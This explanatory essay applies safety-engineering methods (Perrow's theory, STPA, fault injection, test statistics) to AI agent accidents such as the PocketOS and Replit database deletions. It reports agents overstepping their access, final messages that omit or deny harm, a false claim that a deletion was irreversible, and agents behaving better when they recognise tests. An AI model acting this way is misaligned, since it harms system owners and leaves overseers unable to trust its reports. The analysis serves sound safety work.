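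- In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending, though the ship's Aegis system correctly showed it climbing. The display gave its altitude but not whether this was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings themselves. An engineer at the contractor, RCA, had pushed for such an indicator in the 1970s.
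- In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, killing three people, and a third aircraft destroyed a battery that had locked on to it. The system's trouble in telling friend from foe had already come up in training exercises.
- In 2017 the destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen controls had confused the crew about who was steering. When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.
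- In 2021 the United States and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul. The US Air Force scheduled the flights with planning software that its own programmers had developed with constant feedback from users. When the surge in flights overloaded the software, the team made several fixes within 12 hours.

If people knew about a fault and could have fixed it, the accident was hardly inevitable. Perrow would probably call such cases component failures and point out that money and deadlines keep people from fixing known faults. Some details also fit his theory well. On the Vincennes, the computer may have given the airliner a new tracking number and reassigned its old one to a US aircraft that was coming in to land. Anyone who then checked the old number would have learned, correctly, that the aircraft now using it was descending. Ding replies that the developers should at least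 have made the system announce such a change.

Ding chose accidents that other writers had used to illustrate the older theories, which makes the test harder for his own. But hindsight is a problem, because engineers also complain about many designs that never cause an accident. For the Vincennes, he partly avoids this problem by citing government auditors who, before the accident, had gathered evidence of poor testing. The success in Kabul is weaker support because it was a single 17-day operation, and a planning error there would have had less severe consequences than mistakenly firing a missile.

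The distance between users and developers can be even greater with AI agents. At PocketOS, one company made the model, another the programming tool and a third the cloud service, while Crane, the customer, did not realise how much access his token gave. Ding's remedy is to involve users early and revise the software often. This is hard to reconcile with the research on carriers, where people became safe partly by working with equipment that hardly changed. A company that updates its agents every few weeks may respond to complaints quickly but give its staff little time to learn how each version goes wrong.

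### Where AI agents belong on Perrow's chart

Maas, who in 2018 placed many AI systems in the most dangerous corner, thought they might be even more prone to system accidents than nuclear plants, partly because people may not recognise near-accidents in an opaque system and learn from them. But he also thought software was easier to rearrange than a power station, so he suggested slowing systems down, making them less opaque and using a variety of designs, though he called these ideas largely speculative.

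The tools that agents gained in 2025 and 2026 have narrowed Maas's exception for slow human organisations such as courts. An agent that can change a customer's record or send a payment itself no longer has to wait for an official to read its advice, so the tight coupling he expected in war and trading now exists in ordinary offices too.

In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues did not yet consider AI tightly coupled, but they correctly predicted that it would become so. Agents now read one another's messages, share files and operate other companies' services. Bianchi and colleagues also added two features that Perrow's chart lacks. AI is widely available, so an accident can start in far more places than there are reactors. It is also incomplete, which means it has limited accuracy and may fail in a new setting. Wider access to tools makes both features more serious, because an agent can now act on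 a wrong answer.

The proposed confirmation screen has turned out to be a less simple remedy than it seemed. Users of coding agents approve nearly every request, and during the San Francisco blackout, requests for confirmation left Waymo's cars stuck in the road. These requests gave each car more time to avoid a mistake but made all the cars depend on one queue.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to spread. "Normal" means ordinary and does not refer to Perrow's normal accidents. They expect companies to adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, with market pressure and regulation encouraging them to prevent accidents. They exclude military AI from their argument because it involves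 secrecy and different pressures.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods such as giving a system only the access it needs and making its actions reversible, rather than relying on a person to approve every action. They think the person would end up rubber-stamping actions, or the system would lose out to a less safe competitor. The PocketOS case supports their advice, since either method could have prevented the loss.

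The same accident shows a weakness in their forecast. They expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved itself on less important ones. But nobody at PocketOS decided to let the agent manage the live database. The agent found a token that happened to give it access. A company can be slow to adopt AI for dangerous work and still have an agent do some by accident. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that one agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause catastrophic data loss, but they think such a concentration of power would be a bigger problem than the accident itself.

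These writers mostly give AI one place on the chart at a time, which is what Leveson criticised Perrow for doing with whole industries. An article on AIhub makes a related point about responsibility. When an agent deletes a company's live systems, the deletion depends on permissions that people set up, so blaming the machine's "autonomous behaviour" hides their decisions. The same agent can belong in any of the four boxes, depending on what its owner connects it to:

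| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Loosely coupled** | An agent summarises reports for one person, who reads them before doing anything. | Sixty-four agents rewrite a program and sometimes undo one another's work, but they work on a copy that their supervisor can throw away. |
| **Tightly coupled** | An agent sends one kind of payment, which goes out immediately and which nobody can recall. | An agent fixing a test area can reach the live database and its backups through a token meant for another job. |

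Serious accidents also become more likely as companies use more agents. If one task in ten million ends in a serious mistake, and companies run ten million tasks a day, they will have one such mistake a day on average. Some accidents are then almost inevitable, even with very reliable agents. How much harm they do depends on what the agent can access. A mistake in a copy of a program may waste an afternoon's work, while the same mistake in a live database can wipe out a company's records.

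## Finding dangerous interactions before they happen

The owner of an AI agent can look for such mistakes in advance. Engineers call this hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could reach a dangerous state. Two of the older methods work in opposite directions, as the example of a cellar with an electric pump to keep out rainwater shows.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists a system's parts, writes down every way each one could fail, and works out what would follow. The pump's motor could burn out, its switch could stick or its pipe could clog, and in each case the water would rise.

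Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to its causes. For example, a cellar floods if it rains heavily and the pump is not running, and the pump stops if the motor breaks or the power fails. Suppose it rains heavily on 10 per cent of days, the motor is broken on 1 per cent and the power is off on 2 per cent. If these events are independent, the pump is not running on about 3 per cent of days, and the cellar floods on about 0.3 per cent of days (10% × 3%), or about one day a year.

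But storms also bring down power lines. If all the power cuts happen on days of heavy rain, the power is off on a fifth of those days, and the cellar floods on seven or eight days a year. The tree looks the same in both cases, so an analyst who estimates each part's figures separately can get the risk badly wrong.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that the older methods assume each part behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole, with no feedback loops or other indirect effects. They accept that these assumptions are close enough to the truth for the electrical and mechanical equipment that engineers used to build. The assumptions are much less true of systems that depend on software.

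### Accidents in which every part works

Car ferries on the coast of Washington state once came to a standstill because rental cars would not drive off them. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off, as every parked car does on a moving ferry. The device worked as its makers intended and nothing was wrong with the ferries, but the passengers had to wait for tow trucks.

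FMEA could easily have missed this, because an analyst studying the device would mainly have asked what happens if it fails to stop a thief. A fault tree for "cars cannot leave the ferry" could have included the device, but only if the analyst knew about it and thought of the ferry's movement.

Leveson and Thomas also describe a navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft ahead and fired a dummy missile. The software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed, and apparently nobody involved knew this. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. An AI agent that works around an obstacle to finish its job can surprise people in much the same way.

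Tests of AI models have a similar gap. As Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a model's score for safety or fairness describes only one component of a system. Good scores are necessary, but they do not show that the whole system is safe.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, illustrate this with an imaginary agent that resolves calendar clashes. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why, revealing the treatment even though each tool worked correctly.

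### How STPA works

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a matter of control. The analyst studies the commands that people and machines give and the information they get back, and does not have to assume that anything has broken. Leveson and Thomas explain the steps with the automatic brakes of an airliner:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The losses include deaths and damage to the aircraft. One hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that the aircraft must keep its distance.
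2. **Draw who controls what.** The crew switch on the automatic brake controller, which commands the brakes on the wheels. Feedback includes the speed of the wheels and whether they are carrying weight. The drawing also records what each controller needs to know, such as whether the aircraft has landed.
3. **Test each command for four faults.** A command is unsafe if the controller does not give it (no braking on landing), gives it when it is dangerous (braking during take-off), gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order (braking too late after touchdown), or stops it too soon or applies it too long (releasing the brakes before the aircraft has slowed).
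4. **Trace the causes and write the constraints.** A controller may break, follow bad rules or hold a false belief. On a wet runway the wheels can slide without turning, so the brake controller may conclude that the aircraft is still in the air. A correct command can also get lost or have the wrong effect.

A crash in Moscow in 2012 involved both a software error and a mistaken assumption by the pilots. The software on a Tupolev airliner blocked reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, unless the wheels were carrying weight. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches on the wheels did not register any, so the software did not detect the landing. The pilots assumed that reverse thrust would engage as usual and raised the engine power to stop sooner. Because reverse thrust was still blocked, the extra power pushed the aircraft forward until it hit a motorway embankment.

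*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) also traces the crash of the Mars Polar Lander to a false belief. The handbook suggests that the software's specification did not mention the false landing signals because the software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded. But its engineers started it early to spread the processor's work more evenly.

STPA produces no probabilities. Analysts assume the worst conditions and list an unsafe command even where a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work. At PocketOS, written rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions, and an analyst who relied on those rules could have left the deletion off the list.

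### The PocketOS deletion as a worked example

The two losses PocketOS wanted to avoid were rental firms losing their bookings and being unable to hand over cars. One hazard is that live data is missing or wrong. Another is that PocketOS has no recent copy it can restore. Neither hazard includes the AI agent, because a tired engineer could cause both. Leveson and Thomas advise leaving causes out at this stage, since naming one makes it easier to overlook the others.

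The control diagram has three levels. Crane, the founder, gives the agent its jobs and rules. The agent sends commands to the cloud provider, Railway, which carries them out on the storage volume. Crane can also command Railway directly, for example by creating an access token or ordering backups. The agent receives Railway's replies, and Crane sees what the agent writes and what Railway's website shows.

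*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) states that every controller needs a goal, a means to act, feedback on the state of the system it controls, and a model of how that system behaves. The PocketOS agent had a goal and far more means to act than its job required. But it had no feedback showing that the volume was live, and its model of Railway was wrong.

The accounts by Crane and Abdelwahab contain enough detail to identify five unsafe commands, which between them cover all four faults:

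| Fault | Unsafe command | Missing feedback | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Crane does not restrict the token to managing web addresses. | The set-up screens did not make clear how much access the token gave. | A token must allow only what its job needs, and its creator must be able to see what it allows. |
| Not given | PocketOS does not order a backup outside the volume. | By Crane's account, Railway mentioned only in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes the backups. | PocketOS must have a recent copy that survives the deletion of the volume. |
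| Given when unsafe | The agent tells Railway to delete a volume that holds live data. | The agent had no confirmation of which environment used the volume. | An agent working in the staging area must not be able to delete live data. |
| Wrong time | Railway erases the volume before anyone at PocketOS can object. | The token was valid, but nothing showed Railway whether a person wanted the deletion. | A deletion must stay reversible until the owner has had time to notice it. |
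| Applied too long | The token goes on working when nobody is managing web addresses. | Nobody at PocketOS could see that the agent had started using it. | Access must end when the job ends. |

The agent's deletion is the most obvious unsafe command, but three of the others were in place before the agent started its job. An investigation of the model alone would have missed them.

The analyst still has to find out whether the agent's feedback was missing because the information did not exist or because the agent did not look for it. The agent wrote afterwards that it had not checked whether more than one environment used the volume. If that is right, better documentation might not have helped, because the agent might not have read it. A reply from Railway naming the live services on the volume would have given the agent this information before the deletion. The agent might still have deleted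 the volume, so the constraint limits what the agent can do, whatever it knows.

A good constraint also allows more than one solution. Crane wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot supply by itself, and suggests having the user type the volume's name or confirm by text message or email. An analyst would write down the requirement first and then compare these solutions. Typing the name looks weak because the agent could do it too.

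More than one company is often responsible for a constraint. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover a single workspace, project or environment, but none of these limits the kind of action a program can take. Only a separate login system for outside apps offers finer permissions. Crane could have chosen a narrower token, but a program using it might still have been able to delete a volume in the environment the token covered.

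FMEA would probably have found one of these problems more easily than STPA. An analyst going through the parts would ask what happens if the volume is lost and see that the backups are lost too. STPA's diagram of commands and feedback does not usually show where things are physically stored, as Leveson and Thomas acknowledge. PocketOS would have had good reason to use both methods.

Railway responded within days by making deletions by programs reversible for 48 hours, as other deletions already were. This safeguard needed analysing too, because it could confuse users. In the Railway forum thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a user called meirelon complained that deletions were not working. The user had deleted a volume, still saw it in the list, and kept repeating the command. The deletion had worked, but the volume stayed in the list during the 48 hours. Railway had emailed a link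 for cancelling the deletion, but the list was misleading. The confusion did no harm here, but an agent that saw the same list might have tried another, less reversible way to get rid of the volume.

### How well hazard analysis does

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, often involving software. They say that in some cases only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. They add that STPA took much less time and money. Both helped develop the method, and they refer readers to presentations at their own university's workshops for the details.

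*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) supports the claim about results but not the one about time. Participants who used STPA were on average 12 per cent more effective than those who used FMEA, and 21 per cent more effective than those who used fault trees. But they needed 22 minutes longer than the FMEA group, and the fault tree group was the most efficient. The three methods did not differ significantly in how easy participants found them to use. Such a short exercise is a poor guide to an analysis that takes months, but it suggests that STPA's extra findings take more time to produce.

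*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot in which Google applied STPA to the reliability of its own services. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. Google estimated that finding the same defects at the start would probably have allowed it to prevent at least four major incidents. This is encouraging for such a small effort, though it is hard to check whether those incidents would have been prevented.

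Trials on AI systems are newer and provide weaker evidence. Mylius found that STPA can identify causes of harm in advanced AI systems that an unstructured analysis may miss.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied an imaginary AI company whose staff use coding agents. They based the company's set-up on what real companies publish. They used STPA and two related methods instead of FMEA and fault trees because people can lose control of an agent gradually, without any part breaking or any clear starting event.

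They question whether a monitoring system that takes 30 minutes to respond can keep up with agents that act much faster. In STPA's terms, an order to stop the agent that came too late would be the right command at the wrong time. They also found that the published rules named someone who could widen the use of an agent but no one who could narrow it. A real company may have such a person and not mention it, so these findings apply only to the public documents, but they give outsiders precise questions to ask.

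Doshi and colleagues turned the calendar agent's requirements into rules that software can enforce. One rule forbids any email containing details the recipient should not see. Another requires an email to every participant after each change. A program then searched every sequence of steps, up to a set length, in a simplified model of the agent and its tools. It quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell everyone.

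That guarantee is stronger than any test of the language model could give, but it applies only to the simplified model. It also depends on someone correctly labelling the medical appointment as private. None of these trials measured whether the analysis reduced accidents.

### Language models as analysts

STPA is tedious even for a small system. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with five components and 20 commands. Testing each command for four faults gives up to 80 unsafe commands, and four possible causes for each would make 320 scenarios. A company that changes its agents every few weeks is unlikely to pay people to go through such a list each time.

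Language models are good at this work because its tedium doesn't affect them. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, found them effective at working through the checklist of faults, with people reviewing the results. But a model can invent a safety standard or write a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that divides the work between a model and ordinary code. The model proposes the controllers and their commands. The code then creates a blank entry for every combination of command and fault, and the model must fill in each one or explain why it does not apply. This stops the model from skipping a fault, but the model can still fill in an entry badly or omit a command at the start.

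The number of unsafe commands listed depended heavily on the model. On three ordinary systems (a car's emergency brakes, a medical pump and a drone's automatic landing), GPT-4o listed an average of 45 per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Some entries in the longer lists may be trivial or repeat others, and no safety engineer scored the lists, so nobody knows how many of the extra entries mattered. Both models are now old, and current ones may differ less.

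Tetteh and colleagues then used STPA to analyse the tool itself. The dangers they identified included sending out a report with known errors and letting a tampered system description steer the analysis. They wrote eight rules to prevent such problems, such as keeping a record of every request to the model.

When two stronger models analysed the tool, they raised all eight points, while a weaker pair raised three. The researchers take this as evidence that a capable model can work out the rules from the tool's design. But both pairs had the eight rules in their instructions, which weakens this evidence. In one run with no rules, the weaker pair raised six points. An earlier experiment had suggested that fuller instructions steadily improved coverage, but the researchers report that this effect disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled settings.

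They have better evidence on how the tool behaves. They gave it 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as citing a standard that does not exist. Adding 21 specific instructions about safety analysis raised its average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The team wrote the scoring rules themselves, and the test measured only what the tool writes, not whether the systems it analyses become safer.

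A company might also use a model to analyse an agent built on the same model. The two could then miss the same problems, as AI checkers often do, so a person who knows the system still needs to read the analysis.

### What the drawing leaves out

Leveson and Thomas's claim that the four faults are provably complete covers only the ways a given command can be unsafe, so the analysis can still miss a command that nobody listed. Crane did not know that his token could delete anything, so if he had drawn a diagram the week before the accident, it might have shown no link between the agent and the live database.

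He would have had a better chance if he had started from the data instead of the agent. An analyst who asks "What can delete this volume?" has to consider every token that can delete it, and then every program that can read one of those tokens. The analyst still needs accurate answers from the cloud provider.

Carlucci and colleagues also expect that other analysts with the same documents would draw a different structure and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which make an analyst's judgements visible so that others can challenge them. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to trace causes, partly to help beginners, who get stuck at that stage, and partly to help reviewers spot gaps. A finished analysis is therefore useful evidence of a careful search, but it cannot show that the analysts found every hazard.

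An AI agent can make new connections itself, whereas two parts of an aircraft usually exchange commands only if somebody has connected them. The PocketOS agent made one when it picked up a token from an unrelated file, and OpenAI's test agents did so when they left each other notes in a shared software service. A diagram of the system can therefore become out of date within hours.

Doshi and colleagues deal with this by giving each agent one narrow task, because they think it is too hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything. The calendar agent has only three tools, so an analyst can list everything it could do with them and software can block the rest. Nobody can write such a list for a coding agent that can run any command on a computer. Its owner can restrict it to the links in the drawing, which makes it somewhat less useful, or keep comparing the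 drawing with what the agent does.

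## What tests and incident records can show

The most direct way to find out how often an agent goes wrong is to run it many times and count its mistakes, though the count is hardest to interpret when it is zero.

Suppose an agent fails on a fraction p of its tasks, independently each time. The chance that n runs in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large p could be before such a clean record would be surprising, and they usually draw the line at a 5 per cent chance:

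(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The result is a 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate:

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows at 10,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | one every three years or so |

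The agent's true failure rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. If the agent fails once during testing, the tester needs about 4,700 runs to support a limit of one in 1,000, instead of the 3,000 needed with no failures.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported accidents offline to see whether current agents would repeat them. They ran most cases 15 times, which is a small sample, so even where no run caused harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 20 per cent.

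The rule also assumes that the test runs resemble the real work. Three thousand clean runs in a test environment with no stray access token would have been almost no help in estimating the risk at PocketOS.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli explain that software controlling an aircraft may need a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. That is about one failure in ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the average wait would still be 114 years.

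Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough, because each remaining fault is rarer than the last and takes longer to find. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed the first few faults. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

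Running three versions and taking a vote looks more promising, provided the tester can show that the versions fail independently. If they do, and each fails once in a million inputs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But if each version fails once in 100,000 hours and a particular pair fails together once in ten million hours, that is a thousand times more often than independence predicts, and a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

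Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can scientifically justify is "relatively modest".

Few AI agents need to be as reliable as an aircraft's controls, and software agents are much cheaper to copy than aircraft computers. At 90 seconds a task, 30 million test runs would take one machine about 86 years, but 1,000 machines could finish in a month. At five cents a run, the tests would cost $1.5 million, which a large AI company could afford. It would be harder to create 30 million test tasks that resemble real ones and check whether the results are right.

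### Changing models, changing surroundings

These calculations assume that the chance of failure stays the same. When a company replaces the model behind its agent, the clean runs show only how the old model behaved. The new one may well be safer, but nobody can know that until somebody tests it. On 63 of the rebuilt accidents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in 12 per cent of runs, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for the five other models that Wang and colleagues tested.

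A change in an agent's surroundings may matter even more than a change of model. In the same study, differences between the rebuilt cases explained 75 per cent of the variation in how often agents did harm, while differences between models explained 2 per cent. The researchers deliberately chose varied cases, which raises the first figure. Even so, connecting a well-tested agent to a new database could make its past record less reliable as a guide to its behaviour than giving it a new model would.

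Different tests also give conflicting results. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models through four safety tests and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which is no better than chance. They also reviewed 40 such tests and found that the realism of the test environment affects how safe an agent looks.

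An agent may also behave better when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, only 300 of 3,000 clean runs show how it acts when it takes the situation to be real. The upper limit on its failure rate then rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The tester may not know which 300 runs those are.

Wang and colleagues tested whether models recognised the original incidents by showing three models the opening of each rebuilt case. The models correctly named the incident in 12 of 108 cases, and agents repeated the harm in those 12 about as often as in the others. Familiarity with the news stories therefore probably did not distort the results, although a model can recognise that it is being tested without knowing which accident the test copies.

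### Causing faults on purpose

Ordinary tests rarely produce the unusual conditions in which parts interact badly. If a certain database fault occurs once in 10,000 tasks, there is a 74 per cent chance that it will not occur in 3,000 ordinary runs.

Testers can deliberately cause a fault in every run, a method called fault injection. If the fault normally occurs in one task in 10,000 and the agent handles it correctly in all 3,000 test runs, the results support an upper limit of about one failure per 1,000 occurrences of the fault, or one per ten million tasks. Ordinary testing would need 30 million runs without a failure to support the same limit. However, the fault injection result covers only this fault and depends on a good estimate of how often it occurs.

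Engineers call injecting faults into a live system chaos engineering. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) gives the example of Netflix's ChaosMonkey, a program that randomly shuts down servers to check that the system automatically starts new ones. A similar test at Amazon could have slowed down one of the three Enactors to see what the other two did. Injected faults are also repeatable, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes, so testers can subject two designs to exactly the same faults.

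Testers of AI agents were slow to adopt fault injection. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) lists six earlier agent tests, of which only one injected faults, and only in part. Several teams have done so since.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, placed a program between agents and their tools. The program could return errors, wrong values or nothing. They based the mix of faults on more than 57,000 discussion threads from 1,774 public tool projects. With the faults switched on, the agents' average score for completing tasks fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of ten. The larger of the two models lost at least as large a share of its score as the smaller one.

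Part of that fall was unavoidable, because about 91 per cent of the faults in the mix were permanent and even a perfect agent would have had to leave some tasks unfinished. Both models were also modest open-weight ones, and stronger agents may cope better. The tests also found a problem that the faults did not cause. The agent gave a plausible answer without proper evidence from its tools in 27 of 450 runs with faults and in 21 of 450 runs without faults.

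Agents handle obvious faults much better than hidden ones. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agents coped with 92 per cent of faults in running a tool but slightly less than half of faults that corrupted the data it returned. An agent can react to an error message, but it gets no such warning when the data is wrong but plausible.

An interruption halfway through an action is harder still. Suppose an agent orders a refund and the connection drops before the reply arrives. If the agent tries again, the customer may get two refunds, and if it doesn't, the customer may get none. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested different versions of the software that carries out an agent's commands by replaying recorded model responses and crashing the software or repeating requests at chosen moments. In 200 of these trials, each of three simple versions repeated the action 117 times, while a version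 with full safeguards never repeated it.

That version kept a lasting record of each action, labelled the action so that the receiving system could ignore a repeat, and checked with that system after a crash. When Xu removed only the check after a crash, there were still no repeats, but in all 100 crashes the software could not tell whether the action had happened.

The version with full safeguards ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as finished without a proper record, so faults in its record-keeping left 75 of 100 trials unresolved. Xu tested one program on one machine at a time, with a simulated target, so the percentages will differ in other settings.

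### Simulation and staged release

Some interactions appear only when many agents work at once, and a simulation can reproduce these conditions without risking harm. Wang and colleagues ran 70 agents together, half of which lacked a key they needed to finish their work. When one line in a settings file mentioned a shared message board, 11 of the 35 stuck agents went there to ask for their key. When the line named a read-only service instead, none of the 70 did.

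A simulation contains only what its builders thought to include. Someone who simulated PocketOS without knowing how Railway stored backups would probably have put them somewhere safe.

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users first, watches for trouble, and then widens the release. Because the new version runs in real conditions, this can reveal problems that no simulation included. Suppose the new version handles 1 per cent of 10,000 daily tasks and fails once in 100. Over three days, the company can expect about three failures and will very probably see at least one. A full release would have caused about 300 in the same period.

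Rare failures take much longer to find through a staged rollout. At 100 tasks a day, a company needs 30 days without a failure to reach 3,000 clean runs. A small first stage also gives little protection when a single action can do all the damage, as happened at PocketOS.

A small release can also fail to reveal problems that appear only at scale. A trial with twenty Waymo cars, for example, would never have produced the queue of requests that formed during the San Francisco blackout.

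### Four reported accidents

Reports of real accidents can reveal conditions that no tester thought of, but their quality varies a great deal.

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a company that sells programming tools, deleted the live database of SaaStr, a business community. SaaStr's founder was using the agent to build an app and had declared a freeze on changes. According to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), the agent told him that he could not undo the deletion, but Replit's rollback restored the data. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

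The cause of an outage at Amazon in December 2025 is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used, which led to a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", saying that somebody had set up access permissions wrongly and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It says the outage affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption.

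Both accounts can be true. An agent may have chosen to delete the system, and a person may have given it permissions that made this possible. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which would make sense on either account.

The third case rests on a single Reddit post, retold in Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("Database destroyed. It's my fault"). In this account, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website in July 2026. The agent ran a tool that needs a disposable database but gave it the live one, and the tool wiped all 22 tables. The developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources. In this case the agent stopped, told the developer what had happened and took the blame.

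In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing anonymous sources, that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge*. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that during the day the broadcaster, TV4, first said it knew nothing about AI involvement, then denied that an agent had acted independently, and finally blamed "the human factor" at the production company, Mastiff, rather than AI.

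Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the show's premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027. The production company's backup had failed, but the raw footage survived. TV4 has not published its investigation, as Tom's Hardware points out, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion. For now, this case should not count as an AI accident.

### Rebuilding accidents to test their causes

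A report can name the wrong cause even when everyone agrees on the damage, so Wang and colleagues built two versions of each case, usually differing only in the hazard that the report blamed. In the Replit case, they asked an agent to fix a broken search feature during a freeze. In one version, the program's tests used the live database, so running them wiped 1,206 records. In the other, the tests used a temporary database.

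Current models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database, and in none of the 15 runs without it. This supports the claim that the shared database mattered. But two commercial products, Codex and Claude Code, asked for permission and did no harm in three runs each.

Across all 108 rebuilt cases, five models did harm in 18 to 33 per cent of runs with the hazard, and in at most 1 per cent without it. Every rebuilt case contains a hazard that has already caused trouble once, so these rates do not measure how often the models fail in everyday work.

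The study reproduced 89 per cent of its 108 cases overall, but current models failed to reproduce 51 of them in the main runs. Older or weaker models reproduced 23 of those 51, and the researchers reproduced another 16 after revising the rebuilt case or giving agents more time. No model reproduced the remaining 12, which included one version of the Kiro deletion. This doesn't show that Kiro was not at fault, since the public reports include the harmful command but little about what led up to it.

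The rebuilt cases are probably most useful as a test for new models. Running the whole set costs between $0.54 and $47 per model, so a company can repeat it before every release.

### Counting incidents

Two public collections of AI incident reports, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, together hold 3,754 records. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) drew 695 incidents involving agents from these records. Both collections depend largely on press coverage, as does the OECD's official monitor, and press coverage can be wrong. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports against more detailed sources and had to correct 76 of them, usually for a wrong number, date or model name.

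*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that public information about incidents excludes sensitive records such as an agent's chain of thought and browsing history. It recommends that companies keep activity logs and details of the agent's tools, and give them to investigators who ask. Investigators need these logs because an agent's final message may not disclose the harm. In the rebuilt accidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

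Counts of reports can also mislead when the records come from different kinds of sources. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogue 487 records, including 92 failures with no attacker. Their employer sells security products for agents, so their totals are best treated as leads, though they are careful about what the totals mean. In their main group of records, 54 per cent of those involving fully autonomous agents describe actual harm, compared with 8 per cent of those involving assistants. This difference is weaker evidence against autonomy than it looks, because most of the assistant records come from researchers who found a weakness before it hurt anyone, while over half of the autonomous ones come from real attacks and accidents.

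The most serious gap in the incident records is the number of tasks that went well. Without it, the records can't show whether agents became safer. Wang and colleagues found 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. If agents did ten times as many tasks in those ten months as in all of 2025, incidents per task fell. If they did only twice as many, incidents per task roughly tripled.

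Incident records also leave out most near misses. If a narrower token had blocked the PocketOS deletion, Crane would have had no reason to write about it. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System partly fixes this problem in aviation by letting people voluntarily report problems, including ones that did no damage. But Kumar and colleagues note that NASA warns these reports cannot show how often such problems occur.

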